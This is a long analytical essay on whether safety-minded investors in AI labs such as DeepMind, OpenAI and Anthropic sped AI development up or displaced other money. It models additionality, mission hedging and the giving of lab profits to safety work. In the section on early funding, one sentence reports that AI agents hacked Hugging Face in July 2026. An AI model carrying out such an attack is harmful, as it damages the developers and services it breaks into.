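The rise in Anthropic's value may have spared some recipients a similar demand. ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic* notes that this gain and higher cryptocurrency prices made it less urgent for the estate to pursue people who had received FTX's money. If this helped any safety organisations, it is their only known benefit from the profit on the shares.

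### Who owns the shares later?

FTX, by then bankrupt, sold its stake to a state investment company, trading firms, venture capitalists and fund managers at a price that looked attractive. Shareholders have no duty to care about AI safety, so the buyers did not have to share the original investor's good intentions. Some of them may worry about AI, but there is no sign that they promised to do anything for safety.

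If ATIC, which is owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, kept all the shares it bought in the first sale, it would now own about 0.9% of Anthropic, nearly as much as Eric Schmidt owns. At the listing price, its stake would be worth $13.8 billion.

The change of owners probably made little difference to how Anthropic behaves. The shares may have had no votes, and the founders now control most shareholder decisions anyway. This weakens the argument that the original investment was a source of influence, because if it did not matter that ATIC replaced FTX, FTX's ownership probably had not mattered much either.

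The sale of FTX's stake also limits the argument that a safety-minded investor displaces a less careful one. FTX displaced other investors for only about two and a half years before ordinary investors took its place. Investors arguably have the most influence in the early years, so the delay could still have mattered if Bankman-Fried had used it to obtain something lasting, but there is no public evidence that he did.

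Solvent donors face a similar problem, because the shares they sell to fund safety research usually go to the highest bidder. A donor who holds on to shares to keep them from a careless investor can't also use the proceeds from selling them to fund that research.

Donors can reduce the risk of losing their shares to creditors by transferring them to a nonprofit. Moskovitz and Tuna did this with their stake, which should protect it if their own finances ever fail. A similar transfer would probably not have saved FTX's stake, because customers could have sought to recover shares bought with stolen money even from a charity.

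### Was the problem only fraud?

Supporters of investing for safety can argue that FTX's case is about theft and is not evidence against the strategy. If Bankman-Fried had used his own money and kept his businesses solvent, he might now have $37 billion in shares to give away. No court has taken the shares that Tallinn bought in the same round.

This reply is right about the lost profits. What happened at FTX doesn't show that safety philanthropists' gains usually go to creditors. Bankman-Fried also chose to steal, and owning part of an AI lab didn't require him to.

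The Future Fund could have lost its funding even without fraud, because it depended on one man's cryptocurrency businesses and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2022. An honest bankruptcy that year would also have forced a sale of the Anthropic shares and stopped many of the grants that organisations relied on.

His beliefs may have made the risk worse. Someone who spends money on himself has a reason to be cautious, because he gets less from the second billion than from the first, but this doesn't apply to a donor who thinks that twice the money does twice the good. If such a donor could bet a $10 billion fortune on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing everything, he would accept, because on average he would end up with $10.2 billion. If he made five such bets in a row, the chance that he would have anything left is about 3.5%.

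People in effective altruism disagreed about how much blame their ideas deserved. Moskovitz wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that either would be bad. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement and advised the Future Fund, replied to such criticism that its principles forbid reasoning that the ends justify the means. He also admitted that Bankman-Fried had benefited from goodwill towards the movement: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

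The defence that it was only fraud is weakest here. Bankman-Fried's concern about AI helped make him attractive as an investor, but it wasn't evidence that the money was his. Some recipients did check. The trustees of Our World in Data, a research website, turned down a $7.5 million offer from the Future Fund after looking into the source of the money. A lab that prefers investors who share its worries about AI still has to investigate them as carefully as any others.

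## Did this money speed AI up, or take the place of other money?

Jaan Tallinn invested in AI labs on the assumption that somebody would fund them anyway. If so, his money did not get any lab started sooner, and it took the place of money from an investor who might have cared less about safety. Otherwise, he helped speed up a technology that he thinks could kill everyone. Other safety-minded backers took a similar risk, whether or not they saw it that way.

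### Tallinn's argument and his verdict on it

Funding rounds are limited in size, so money from investors who worry about AI leaves less room for money from those who don't. Tallinn relied on this displacement. By 2023, he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor.

He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the beginning. He thought it was great to have a lab that focused on safety, but he also told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might make the others hurry. He didn't want a board seat himself, but he used the access that came with his investment to argue for someone he trusted, Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI and did become a director. This is the clearest known case of an early backer affecting who sat on Anthropic's board, though the founders may have wanted Muehlhauser anyway.

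In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor, "Plan A failed." Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had just declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he saw a "dissonance" between their private worries and their public conduct. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading labs. But he thought the technology was advancing so fast that even conscientious companies could no longer control it, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

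His money may well still have displaced money from less careful investors, as he intended, but made little difference because competition put the same pressure on a lab whoever owned its shares. He came close to this view in his April 2026 interview with Manifold, where he said that until recently AI companies had not had "much free will" because each had to release its best model as quickly as possible to keep revenue and investment coming in.

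Tallinn has since described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. That is a different defence from saying that his money took the place of other investors' money, though he still maintains that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. His view of the danger has not softened. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. He wanted a moratorium on training that would let people keep using existing models. He had once hoped to make a lab more careful from the inside, but he now described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

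### A simple model

Additionality is the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. When someone invests in an AI lab, part of that difference may be acceleration, meaning that AI reaches a given level of capability sooner.

Let *p* be the chance that another investor would have supplied the same sum at once, and *d* the delay to the lab if nobody had. The expected acceleration is (1 − *p*) × *d*. If *p* is 0.8 and *d* is 6 months, the investment brings the lab's work forward by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months on average. These figures, like the others in this table, are illustrative.

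| Chance that someone else pays at once (*p*) | 3-month delay otherwise | 6-month delay otherwise | 12-month delay otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.95 | 0.15 months | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small errors in estimating *p* matter a great deal when *p* is high. An investor who estimates *p* at 95% when it is 80% underestimates the acceleration by a factor of four. Nobody can observe *p* directly, and someone who wants to invest has a reason to guess high.

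The model estimates how long one lab would have been delayed without the money. The effect on AI as a whole also depends on how much of that delay the rest of the field would share. That share may be close to zero if the lab is well behind the leaders. It will be higher if the lab is setting the pace, or if its arrival makes rivals spend more and release models sooner. It could also be negative, meaning that delaying the lab would speed up the field. Anthropic's founders, for example, had helped build GPT-3, and if they had failed to raise money, some of them might have gone on speeding up OpenAI's work.

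In this model, a fully replaceable investor (*p* = 1) doesn't speed AI up but can still change who invests in a lab. Suppose that replacing a careless investor with a careful one does as much good as delaying AI by *g* months. This can happen only if someone else was ready to pay, so the expected good is *p* × *g*. The investment breaks even when that equals the expected acceleration, (1 − *p*) × *d*. If *d* is 6 months, *g* has to be at least 6 months when *p* is 0.5, 1.5 months when *p* is 0.8, and about ten days when *p* is 0.95. This leaves out any good the investor does at a lab that would otherwise have had to wait for funding.

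An investment therefore does less harm if someone else would have made it anyway, but that doesn't make it useful. If a careful investor behaves exactly as a careless one would have, *g* is zero and the investment achieves nothing.

A venture capitalist who loses a place in Anthropic's round to a safety philanthropist still has money to invest. They may put the same sum into a competitor, in which case the philanthropist has protected one lab and indirectly funded another. How often this happens depends on whether AI is short of money or of people. If only a few teams can build frontier models and all of them already have backers, the displaced money probably goes into something unrelated, but if good teams are waiting for funds, it adds to the AI race.

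The other complication is that several safety-minded investors may reason alike. Suppose two backers each correctly think that if they alone declined, there would be a 90% chance of someone else stepping in, and that the lab would otherwise be delayed by six months. Each calculates that investing speeds the lab up by an average of 0.6 months. But if both declined, the chance of replacing them might fall to 50%. Together they would then have sped the lab up by an average of three months, while their separate estimates add up to only 1.2. Tallinn has accepted that this is a fair criticism, since his policy resembles Dustin Moskovitz's. How much weight it deserves depends on how closely investors' decisions are linked. At least one person who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic thinks they are hardly linked in this way. He declined for simpler reasons, including that he did not want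 to signal approval of the company's plans.

### What research on social investing adds

People who invest for social ends in other industries have argued about additionality for years. In *How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value*, Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2018) distinguish between owning companies whose conduct matches one's values, which is fairly easy, and causing a company to create more social value, which they find far more difficult. Investors often confuse these two aims. Someone can achieve the first by buying shares in an admirable company from a previous owner, even if the company carries on as before.

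They also distinguish investors who accept a lower financial return for a social benefit from those who want the full market return. Investors who accept a lower return can add something by funding a company on terms that ordinary investors would refuse. Those who pay the going price have to contribute something else that others would not, such as spotting a company that the market has overlooked or helping to run it well.

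Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised as much for their Series A from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation, but chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. If so, the founders made a concession, giving up a larger share of the company for investors who would put less pressure on them to make a profit. That would be good evidence that this money took the place of other money, since the founders were best placed to judge and thought the choice of investors was worth giving up equity for. However, Tallinn was one of those investors and has a reason to believe this account.

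Selling shares on principle often changes little either. In theory, new buyers demand a discount, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, so it takes on fewer projects. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) modelled the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. It depends mainly on how much wealth the objectors control, how much of the market they shun, and how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market. Someone who already owns shares in hundreds of similar companies can hold a little more of the shunned one at almost no extra risk, so they need only a tiny discount. With realistic figures, the effect on the cost of capital was too small to change a company's decisions. Berk and van Binsbergen also found no detectable effect in data on companies whose environmental and social status had changed.

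Berk and van Binsbergen argue in their slides that selling shares replaces one owner with another, who is unlikely to push for better behaviour. They conclude that people with a conscience should buy shares and use the votes. The two are finance professors with no connection to AI, but their reasoning is close to Tallinn's.

But the calculation applies to large companies whose shares trade every day. A young private lab sells newly issued shares, so it can spend the money on salaries and computers. Alpha Architect (2025), an investment firm, makes the same distinction in its summary of the paper, which lists buying new shares among the approaches more effective than divesting. A young lab may also have few willing buyers, because they cannot sell for years and there are not hundreds of similar labs to spread their risk over. If one refuses, the lab may have to scale back its plans or wait.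 Refusing to invest in a young lab can therefore achieve much more than selling shares in Amazon, and an early investor bears more responsibility for what the lab later does.

### Who else was ready to pay?

DeepMind struggled to find its first funding, and Peter Thiel supplied most of it, so he was much harder to replace than any later investor. But he wanted AI to arrive sooner, which makes his investment a poor example of a safety-minded investor taking the place of others.

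Tallinn's fund invested later, in a third round that raised $25 million, $40 million short of its target. When a round has room for more investors, each investor's money adds to the total instead of replacing someone else's. The two main investors provided about 90% of the $25 million, so if the round paid for a year of work, Tallinn's share paid for five weeks at most. Refusing to invest in DeepMind in 2013 could even have sped AI up, by hastening the company's sale to a buyer with far more computing power.

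Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was harder to replace than the $1 billion in pledges announced by OpenAI's founders in 2015 would suggest. OpenAI later said that its charity had received only about $130 million in total donations. By that count, the grant made up nearly a quarter of them. Rich people liked the idea enough to pledge money, but few turned out to be ready to fund it at that scale.

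OpenAI thought it might need $150 million for 2018. At that rate, the entire three-year grant would have covered less than two and a half months. Microsoft's first $1 billion, which arrived in 2019, was much larger than the earlier donations. The grant's defenders care more about the board seat than the money. One of them said it would be an excellent trade if the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A sceptic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might do more harm than a 5% shift in focus would do good. Neither had much evidence for the percentages.

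Anthropic had better fundraising prospects in 2021 than DeepMind did a decade earlier. Forbes.kz reports that Dario Amodei approached several investors, while Semafor reports that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Both may be true, and neither suggests that Amodei was running out of options. Tallinn says that in most alternative scenarios he can imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. One of his sharpest critics accepts that Anthropic already had enough interest to raise perhaps a few hundred million dollars.

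Two similar startups raised much less than Anthropic's $124 million at around that time, mainly from venture capitalists. Cohere, founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million in September 2021, and Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice-president, raised $65 million in April 2022. Anthropic had a stronger team than either, so it could probably have raised the whole sum from other investors, though perhaps not all of it straight away. The large sums that other former OpenAI leaders raised later are weaker evidence of this, because ChatGPT had by then changed what investors would fund.

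FTX appears to have been the hardest of Anthropic's backers to replace. It supplied $500 million of the Series B that Anthropic announced in April 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT came out. At the time, no obvious alternative investor was offering a new language-model company nearly as much. Google's investment of about $300 million became public only in early 2023. Without FTX, Anthropic might have raised a smaller round and trained smaller models for most of a year. Money would have been easy to find once ChatGPT came out, which limits how long the delay could have lasted.

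FTX probably did more than any other investor to speed Anthropic up, and its investment is also the hardest to justify as taking the place of other money. Anthropic announced no board seat for FTX, and Tallinn has described FTX's shares as non-voting, so FTX had almost no say in what Anthropic did.

The next table applies the model to these cases. The values are guesses meant only to show roughly how the cases compare, and they apply to the lab, not to AI as a whole.

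| Investment | Chance of quick replacement (*p*) | Delay otherwise (*d*) | Expected acceleration of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's part of DeepMind's third round | 0.2 | 1 month | 0.8 months |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | 0.5 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Anthropic's Series A, all backers together | 0.9 | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| FTX's part of Anthropic's Series B | 0.4 | 9 months | 5.4 months |

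Later investments in Anthropic were much larger. Amazon has committed about $8 billion, 65 times the whole Series A, according to Dubach's personal blog, *Two Anthropics*. In February 2026 the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion round. A safety-minded investor who had put $100 million into that round would have supplied a third of one per cent of it, and other investors would have replaced that money at once. Tallinn told Manifold that the world now spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, which works out to the $124 million of the Series A every 65 minutes.

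A small investment that gets a lab started matters more than a large one that arrives when ten other investors are waiting. Google and Amazon could put billions into Anthropic because it already existed and had models to show them. Comparing totals, a common way to dismiss the early investments, is therefore misleading. The better reason to think the safety donors' money made little difference in 2021 is that venture capitalists would probably have funded the Series A themselves.

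### Did safety donors start the race?

Critics of the donors look at the whole sequence of funding rather than single rounds. They argue that at each step, somebody who feared a reckless lab helped create another. One critic traces DeepMind's early money to the rationalists, a community that formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Thiel gave to MIRI and met Hassabis at one of its events, and Tallinn was the community's most important donor. Worry about Google's control of DeepMind then helped bring about OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy funded. People who worried about OpenAI left to start Anthropic, with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

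Another critic, writing about Anthropic, argues that its founders were moderate accelerationists from the start, who repeatedly chose to do things that sped AI up while describing their work as safety. The critic thinks that people who worried about AI should have agreed among themselves not to help start another such company, but admits that they would have given up a lot by doing so, including the founders' goodwill and any profits.

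A safety donor's investment could speed AI up even if other investors would have supplied the same money. A well-known donor who invests in a lab also vouches for it, which can help the lab hire people who would not work for an ordinary AI company. Tallinn thinks it is plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to sympathetic investors helped Anthropic make its first hires. He hesitated at the time over whether to give the lab his approval, and discussed the question with Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. He has since tried to imagine a world in which he declined to invest, and does not find it obviously better.

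The effect on hiring may have been larger than the effect of the money. One defender of the OpenAI grant guessed that people with safety motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than $30 million could have, but added that the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. Even the low end of that guess is longer than any acceleration in the tables above except the 12-month delay at even odds, which it equals. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, saying that dozens of people there work on making AI more capable who would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, a reputation for caution now helps recruit people into the AI race. Venture capitalists could have replaced Tallinn's money in 2021, but they could not have replaced his standing among those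 people.

However, Google had set up its own large deep-learning group by 2011, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither depended on Tallinn or Open Philanthropy, so it goes too far to say that safety donors started the race. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the world would probably still have had powerful language models, though later and from fewer companies.

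The critics' best evidence is the number of companies. By Tallinn's own account, the arrival of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ruined Hassabis's plan to build a lead and then stop, and Tallinn helped to fund Anthropic. A donor who believed in that plan in 2011 had a strong reason not to fund a rival in 2021, although it's fair to doubt that Hassabis would have stopped or that Google would have let him.

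Tallinn is uncertain about more than his investments. He told Manifold that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is much easier to be confident that you will have an effect than that the effect will be good. Much of the technical research that safety donors paid for has also made AI more capable.

### Does a careful lab at the frontier raise standards?

Anthropic's defenders can accept that it added to the competition and still think it was worth funding. Dubach sets out the argument that somebody will be at the frontier, and that if careful labs stay away, careless ones will set the norms there. A careful lab that keeps up can attract the best alignment researchers and publish its safety practices for others to copy. On this view, the investors gained something even if they had no influence, so long as the founders were the right people.

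The best evidence for it is the spread of written safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, because the British government had asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR, a nonprofit that tests models, had been promoting the idea to several labs. But Anthropic went first, and other labs could have ignored it more easily if its models had not been competitive.

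Anthropic has also held models back. Tallinn told Semafor that it could have released Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the rush that followed was at least as fast as any Claude could have started. Anthropic lost a head start by waiting, and the delay did not slow anyone else down for long.

In 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of a more capable model, Mythos. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies will not regulate themselves, and hoped it would ease the pressure on other companies. When Manifold's host asked whether he had played a part, he answered, "not directly". He was also encouraged that Amodei and Hassabis had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos that January. He had backed both their labs, which suggests that he was good at picking founders who take the risk seriously.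 He doesn't think either can slow down alone, because a company that did so would drop out of the race while the others continued.

Anthropic's leaders do not claim to have escaped that pressure. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial demands. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His candour is some evidence that Anthropic's culture differs from other labs', since an employee of a more secretive company might not have said this. But such a plan is what would justify Anthropic's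 work at the frontier, and by his account the company had not produced one after five years there.

A more recent exchange bears on whether other labs copy Anthropic's caution. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how well his company's models predict text before the later stages of training, and proposed industry-wide limits based partly on that measure. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in December with Anthropic's data. Dina reports that Kaplan saw strengths in the measure but objected to using it alone as a limit, because labs would then rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that he thinks may be riskier. His objection may be sound, but if Anthropic were leading other labs towards restraint, one would expect it to propose such limits rather than raise difficulties with OpenAI's proposal.

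## Can profits given to safety work justify the investment?

An investor might fail to influence a lab, and even speed AI up, and still end up with far more money to spend on safety. Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety depends on this possibility. Anthropic's listing has made the argument more tempting, because its earliest backers' shares are now worth hundreds of times what they paid. But only part of the gain counts in favour of the investment, and the money has to reach people who can use it before the danger arrives.

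### The break-even sum

Suppose a donor invests a sum *I* in a lab, ends up with *M* times as much after tax, and gives a fraction *s* of the total to safety work. The gift is *s* × *M* × *I*. If the donor had invested in an ordinary portfolio instead, the money would have grown to *m* times the original sum. If the donor would have given the same fraction of that to safety work, investing in the lab added only *s* × (*M* − *m*) × *I* to the gift.

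The good this extra money does has to outweigh the harm from any acceleration. The donor could also have given *I* to safety work at once, so the later gift has to do more good than that immediate gift would have. The donor can't both invest the same money and give it away, so the investment is justified only if the lab shares beat each alternative separately.

For example, a donor might put $10 million into a lab in 2021, sell in 2027 for 100 times as much, and give half to safety. An ordinary portfolio would have doubled over the same period. If a dollar does 20% less good for each year of waiting, because early money trains researchers and starts organisations that later work builds on, then a dollar given in 2027 does as much good as 26 cents given in 2021. The $500 million gift is therefore worth $131 million in 2021 terms, compared with $2.6 million for giving half of the ordinary portfolio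 and $10 million for giving the original money at once. Investing in the lab is better than giving at once only if the harm from accelerating AI is less than the difference of $121 million.

The table varies these assumptions. For simplicity, the ordinary portfolio doubles in every row. The last column is based on a comparison with giving at once, which is the harder alternative to beat in every case.

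| Multiple (*M*) | Share given (*s*) | Years before sale | Gift | Value when invested | Most harm it could outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 6 | $500 million | $131 million | $121 million |
| 100 | 10% | 6 | $100 million | $26 million | $16 million |
| 100 | 90% | 6 | $900 million | $236 million | $226 million |
| 100 | 50% | 3 | $500 million | $256 million | $246 million |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | $500 million | $54 million | $44 million |
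| 10 | 50% | 6 | $50 million | $13 million | $3 million |
| 5 | 50% | 6 | $25 million | $7 million | None |

Whether $121 million is enough depends on what a delay is worth. If the whole Series A brought Anthropic's work forward by 0.6 months, which is a rough guess, a $10 million share of it accounts for about a day and a half. The gift then outweighs the harm unless delaying the lab by a month is worth more than $2.5 billion of safety giving. Tallinn told Manifold that the world almost certainly spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, so a critic would have to value a month's delay above two and a half years of the whole field's work. Someone who thinks governments need time more than research might well prefer the delay. With a tenfold return, the threshold falls to $64 million for a month's delay, which may be roughly what the field spends in a month. Neither threshold accounts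 for any help that a donor's approval gave the lab in hiring.

A hundredfold return looks modest now, since Eric Schmidt's Series A shares have risen at least 180-fold on the reported figures. But in 2021 nobody knew the shares would rise that much, and most young companies fail. If the lab had a one in 20 chance of returning 100 times the money and would otherwise have returned nothing, the expected return was five times the money. On average, the donor would then have done more good by giving the $10 million away immediately, even if the investment did not speed up AI development. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of success had to be about one in 13 for investing to do as much good as giving immediately.

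Safety philanthropists had some reason to expect better than usual odds of a profit. They thought powerful AI was coming when most investors did not, so shares in a strong AI lab may have looked cheap to them.

### Mission hedging

So far, the calculation assumes that a dollar does the same amount of good however AI turns out. If a dollar does more good in some futures than in others, a donor should consider the futures in which an investment pays off as well as its average return. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse.

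The economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out the first formal model of the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Roth Tran argues that foundations miss an opportunity when they refuse to own companies whose business they oppose, or when they simply seek the best return. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, could own more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If people smoke more than expected, the shares rise and the foundation has more to spend when more people need its help.

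In her model, a foundation divides its endowment among various assets. An unexpected event then changes both the returns on those assets and the level of the harmful activity, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the activity. Let *U*<sub>A</sub> be the good that one more dollar does after the event, and let *r*<sub>j</sub> and *r*<sub>k</sub> be the returns on two assets. Moving a dollar from asset *k* to asset *j* changes the expected good by:

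Cov(*U*<sub>A</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub>) + E[*U*<sub>A</sub>] × E[*r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub>]

The term after the plus sign is the average usefulness of a dollar multiplied by the difference in average returns, which any investor would consider. The covariance before it is positive when asset *j* tends to do better than asset *k* in futures where a dollar does the most good. A foundation can therefore gain from choosing *j* even if *j* earns less on average.

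In an invented example, slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by one dollar | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $10 million in an ordinary portfolio becomes | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10 million in AI shares becomes | $5 million | $30 million | $17.5 million |
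| Good done with the ordinary portfolio | 20 million | 60 million | 40 million |
| Good done with the AI shares | 5 million | 90 million | 47.5 million |

The AI shares earn less on average, but donating the proceeds does 19% more good. In the formula, the covariance is 1.25 and the return term is −0.5, so each dollar moved into AI shares adds 0.75 units of good.

All this depends on a dollar doing more good when AI advances quickly. Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar given to other causes might similarly do more good when the problem is worse. Damage may grow at an increasing rate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or a programme may remove a fraction of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a certain percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

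Writers on effective altruism forums have tried to find an equivalent for AI. One compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might solve the problem. If powerful AI is decades away, somebody else will probably draw the crucial idea in time. If it is a few years away, each draw matters more. But the same writer says the argument could go the other way. If making AI safe takes a certain amount of work and fast progress leaves no chance of finishing it, an extra dollar achieves little. Suppose a dollar does half a unit of good when progress is fast, instead of three. Money from the AI shares then does 10 million units of good on average, compared with 15 million for money from the ordinary portfolio.

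AI shares also have to rise when AI advances, which is uncertain. The same writer tested this in 2022, before ChatGPT, when investors could buy shares in few companies that worked only on AI. Across American industries over about 40 years, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only 0.21 (1 would mean they moved in perfect step). Shares in chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely more than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. Under most of the assumptions the writer tried, mission hedging did less good than a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

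Those correlations are probably higher now, because chip companies earn much more of their money from AI and Anthropic earns nearly all of its money that way. But a single lab is still a poor hedge. If OpenAI or Google had left Anthropic far behind, AI could have advanced quickly while Anthropic's shares became worthless. A serious accident might also turn the public against AI companies and bring down their share prices just as safety work became more urgent. A moratorium of the kind Tallinn wants would probably lower share prices too, but this would damage the strategy less, since donors would have more time and need less money.

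Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and that she was not arguing against divestment in general. Mission hedging suits a donor who is confident that one problem matters most. A donor who might later switch from AI to global health would be better off with the investments that earn the most.

### When the money comes too late, or all at once

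Gains on AI shares help safety only after someone sells the shares, makes a grant and finds people to do the work. If AI went from manageable to uncontrollable within a few months, a safety donor might be richer than ever but have no time to spend the money. If Tallinn is right to fear extinction within a few years, money from shares sold in 2027 will come too late to put new researchers through graduate school, though perhaps not too late to fund a political campaign.

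Redwood Research is an example of how much early money can matter. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the attack, according to Smith. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started years earlier. A donor who had kept the same money in shares until July could have offered to pay for an investigation, but might have found nobody able to do it.

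Donors with AI shares also tend to get rich at the same time as each other. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that if the owners spend 10% of this a year, they will spend about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

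Much of this money has only been promised. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth nearly $80 billion at the last price before the listing, but the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the listing price of $83, the pledged shares are worth about $112 billion. Anthropic has also said it will commit 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund. *From Carnegie to Claude* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) estimates that these shares would be worth around $100 billion if the company reaches a value of $2 trillion. At $1.6 trillion, they would be worth $80 billion.

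If only 5% of the $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would have about $2 billion more to spend each year. It now spends less than $1 billion, so its budget would at least triple. Grantmakers often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to total spending, because the best projects get funded first. On that assumption, tripling the budget cuts the value of an extra dollar to a third. In the main example above, the $500 million gift could then outweigh only $34 million of harm instead of $121 million.

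Some evidence suggests that the field could use more money. In early 2025 Tallinn wrote that funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund were becoming "ridiculously contested". Berger also sees much for philanthropy to do, partly because government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Money can pay for computing power and public campaigns as well as for researchers, who take years to train. Tallinn told Manifold that he now focuses more on building public demand for rules on AI, because talking to legislators has achieved little with the current American administration. Such a campaign could quickly absorb more money than a small research group could.

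### Buying listed shares and funding a young lab

In her basic model, Roth Tran assumes that buying a company's shares does not increase the activity the foundation opposes. This is nearly true for listed shares, and she found little evidence in existing research that a foundation's investment would have much effect. In one model she cites, a polluting company cleans up only if the investors who shun it hold at least 20% of all investments. By comparison, the foundations that had promised to sell their fossil fuel shares, and whose assets she could check, averaged $116 million in assets.

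Someone who buys Anthropic shares today is in much the same position. Dina reports that the company will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December 2026. Funds that track the index will then need to own its shares. A study Roth Tran cites found that joining the S&P 500, a similar but larger index, can raise a company's share price by up to 3%. If all that buying moves the price so little, a charity buying $10 million of shares will have no noticeable effect on it.

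The Series A investors, by contrast, gave Anthropic new money. Roth Tran's full model subtracts any donations the foundation loses because people dislike what it owns, and any increase the investment causes in the harmful activity. She could treat that increase as negligible for a large tobacco company, but it may be the largest term for a new lab. Writers who favour mission hedging generally accept this, and some warn specifically against giving start-up money to a company whose work the donor wants to prevent.

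Roth Tran suggests that foundations worried about causing harm buy a related asset instead, such as shares in a medical device company whose sales depend on smoking. AI donors had an even closer substitute in second-hand shares of the labs themselves. When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, none of the money went to Anthropic. By the listing, those shares had risen nearly 28-fold, allowing for the likely share split, so a donor who bought $10 million of them and gave half the proceeds to safety would have given about $140 million. Buying second-hand shares does make funding new labs more attractive by helping earlier investors cash out, but only slightly and indirectly.

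Tallinn could not have made as much by buying shares from the estate. On the same rough figures, $10 million of Series A shares grew to at least $1.8 billion, while $10 million of shares bought from the estate grew to $280 million. The defence based on profits is therefore strongest for the early investments that were also most likely to speed AI up. A donor who wanted only to hedge could have waited for a chance to buy second-hand shares, and would have had less money to give but also less responsibility for speeding AI up.

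### What have the profits paid for?

There is little public evidence that profits from AI labs have reached safety work so far. DeepMind's investors have had the longest to spend theirs, since they sold in January 2014. Tallinn's stake was worth about $6 million, and there is no documented link between that money and any grant. He was already rich from Skype, and Semafor reports that his Skype fortune also paid for his investments in labs. In 2020, before Anthropic existed, Fortune described him as a prominent donor to the Future of Humanity Institute and a donor to MIRI. Even if he gave away everything he made from DeepMind, it would have been a small part of his giving.

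Thiel, DeepMind's largest early backer, made far more from the company, perhaps £70 million (roughly $115 million at the time). His foundation's recorded gifts to MIRI come to less than 2% of that. He may have supported other safety work, but he doesn't seem to have given much of his profit to AI safety.

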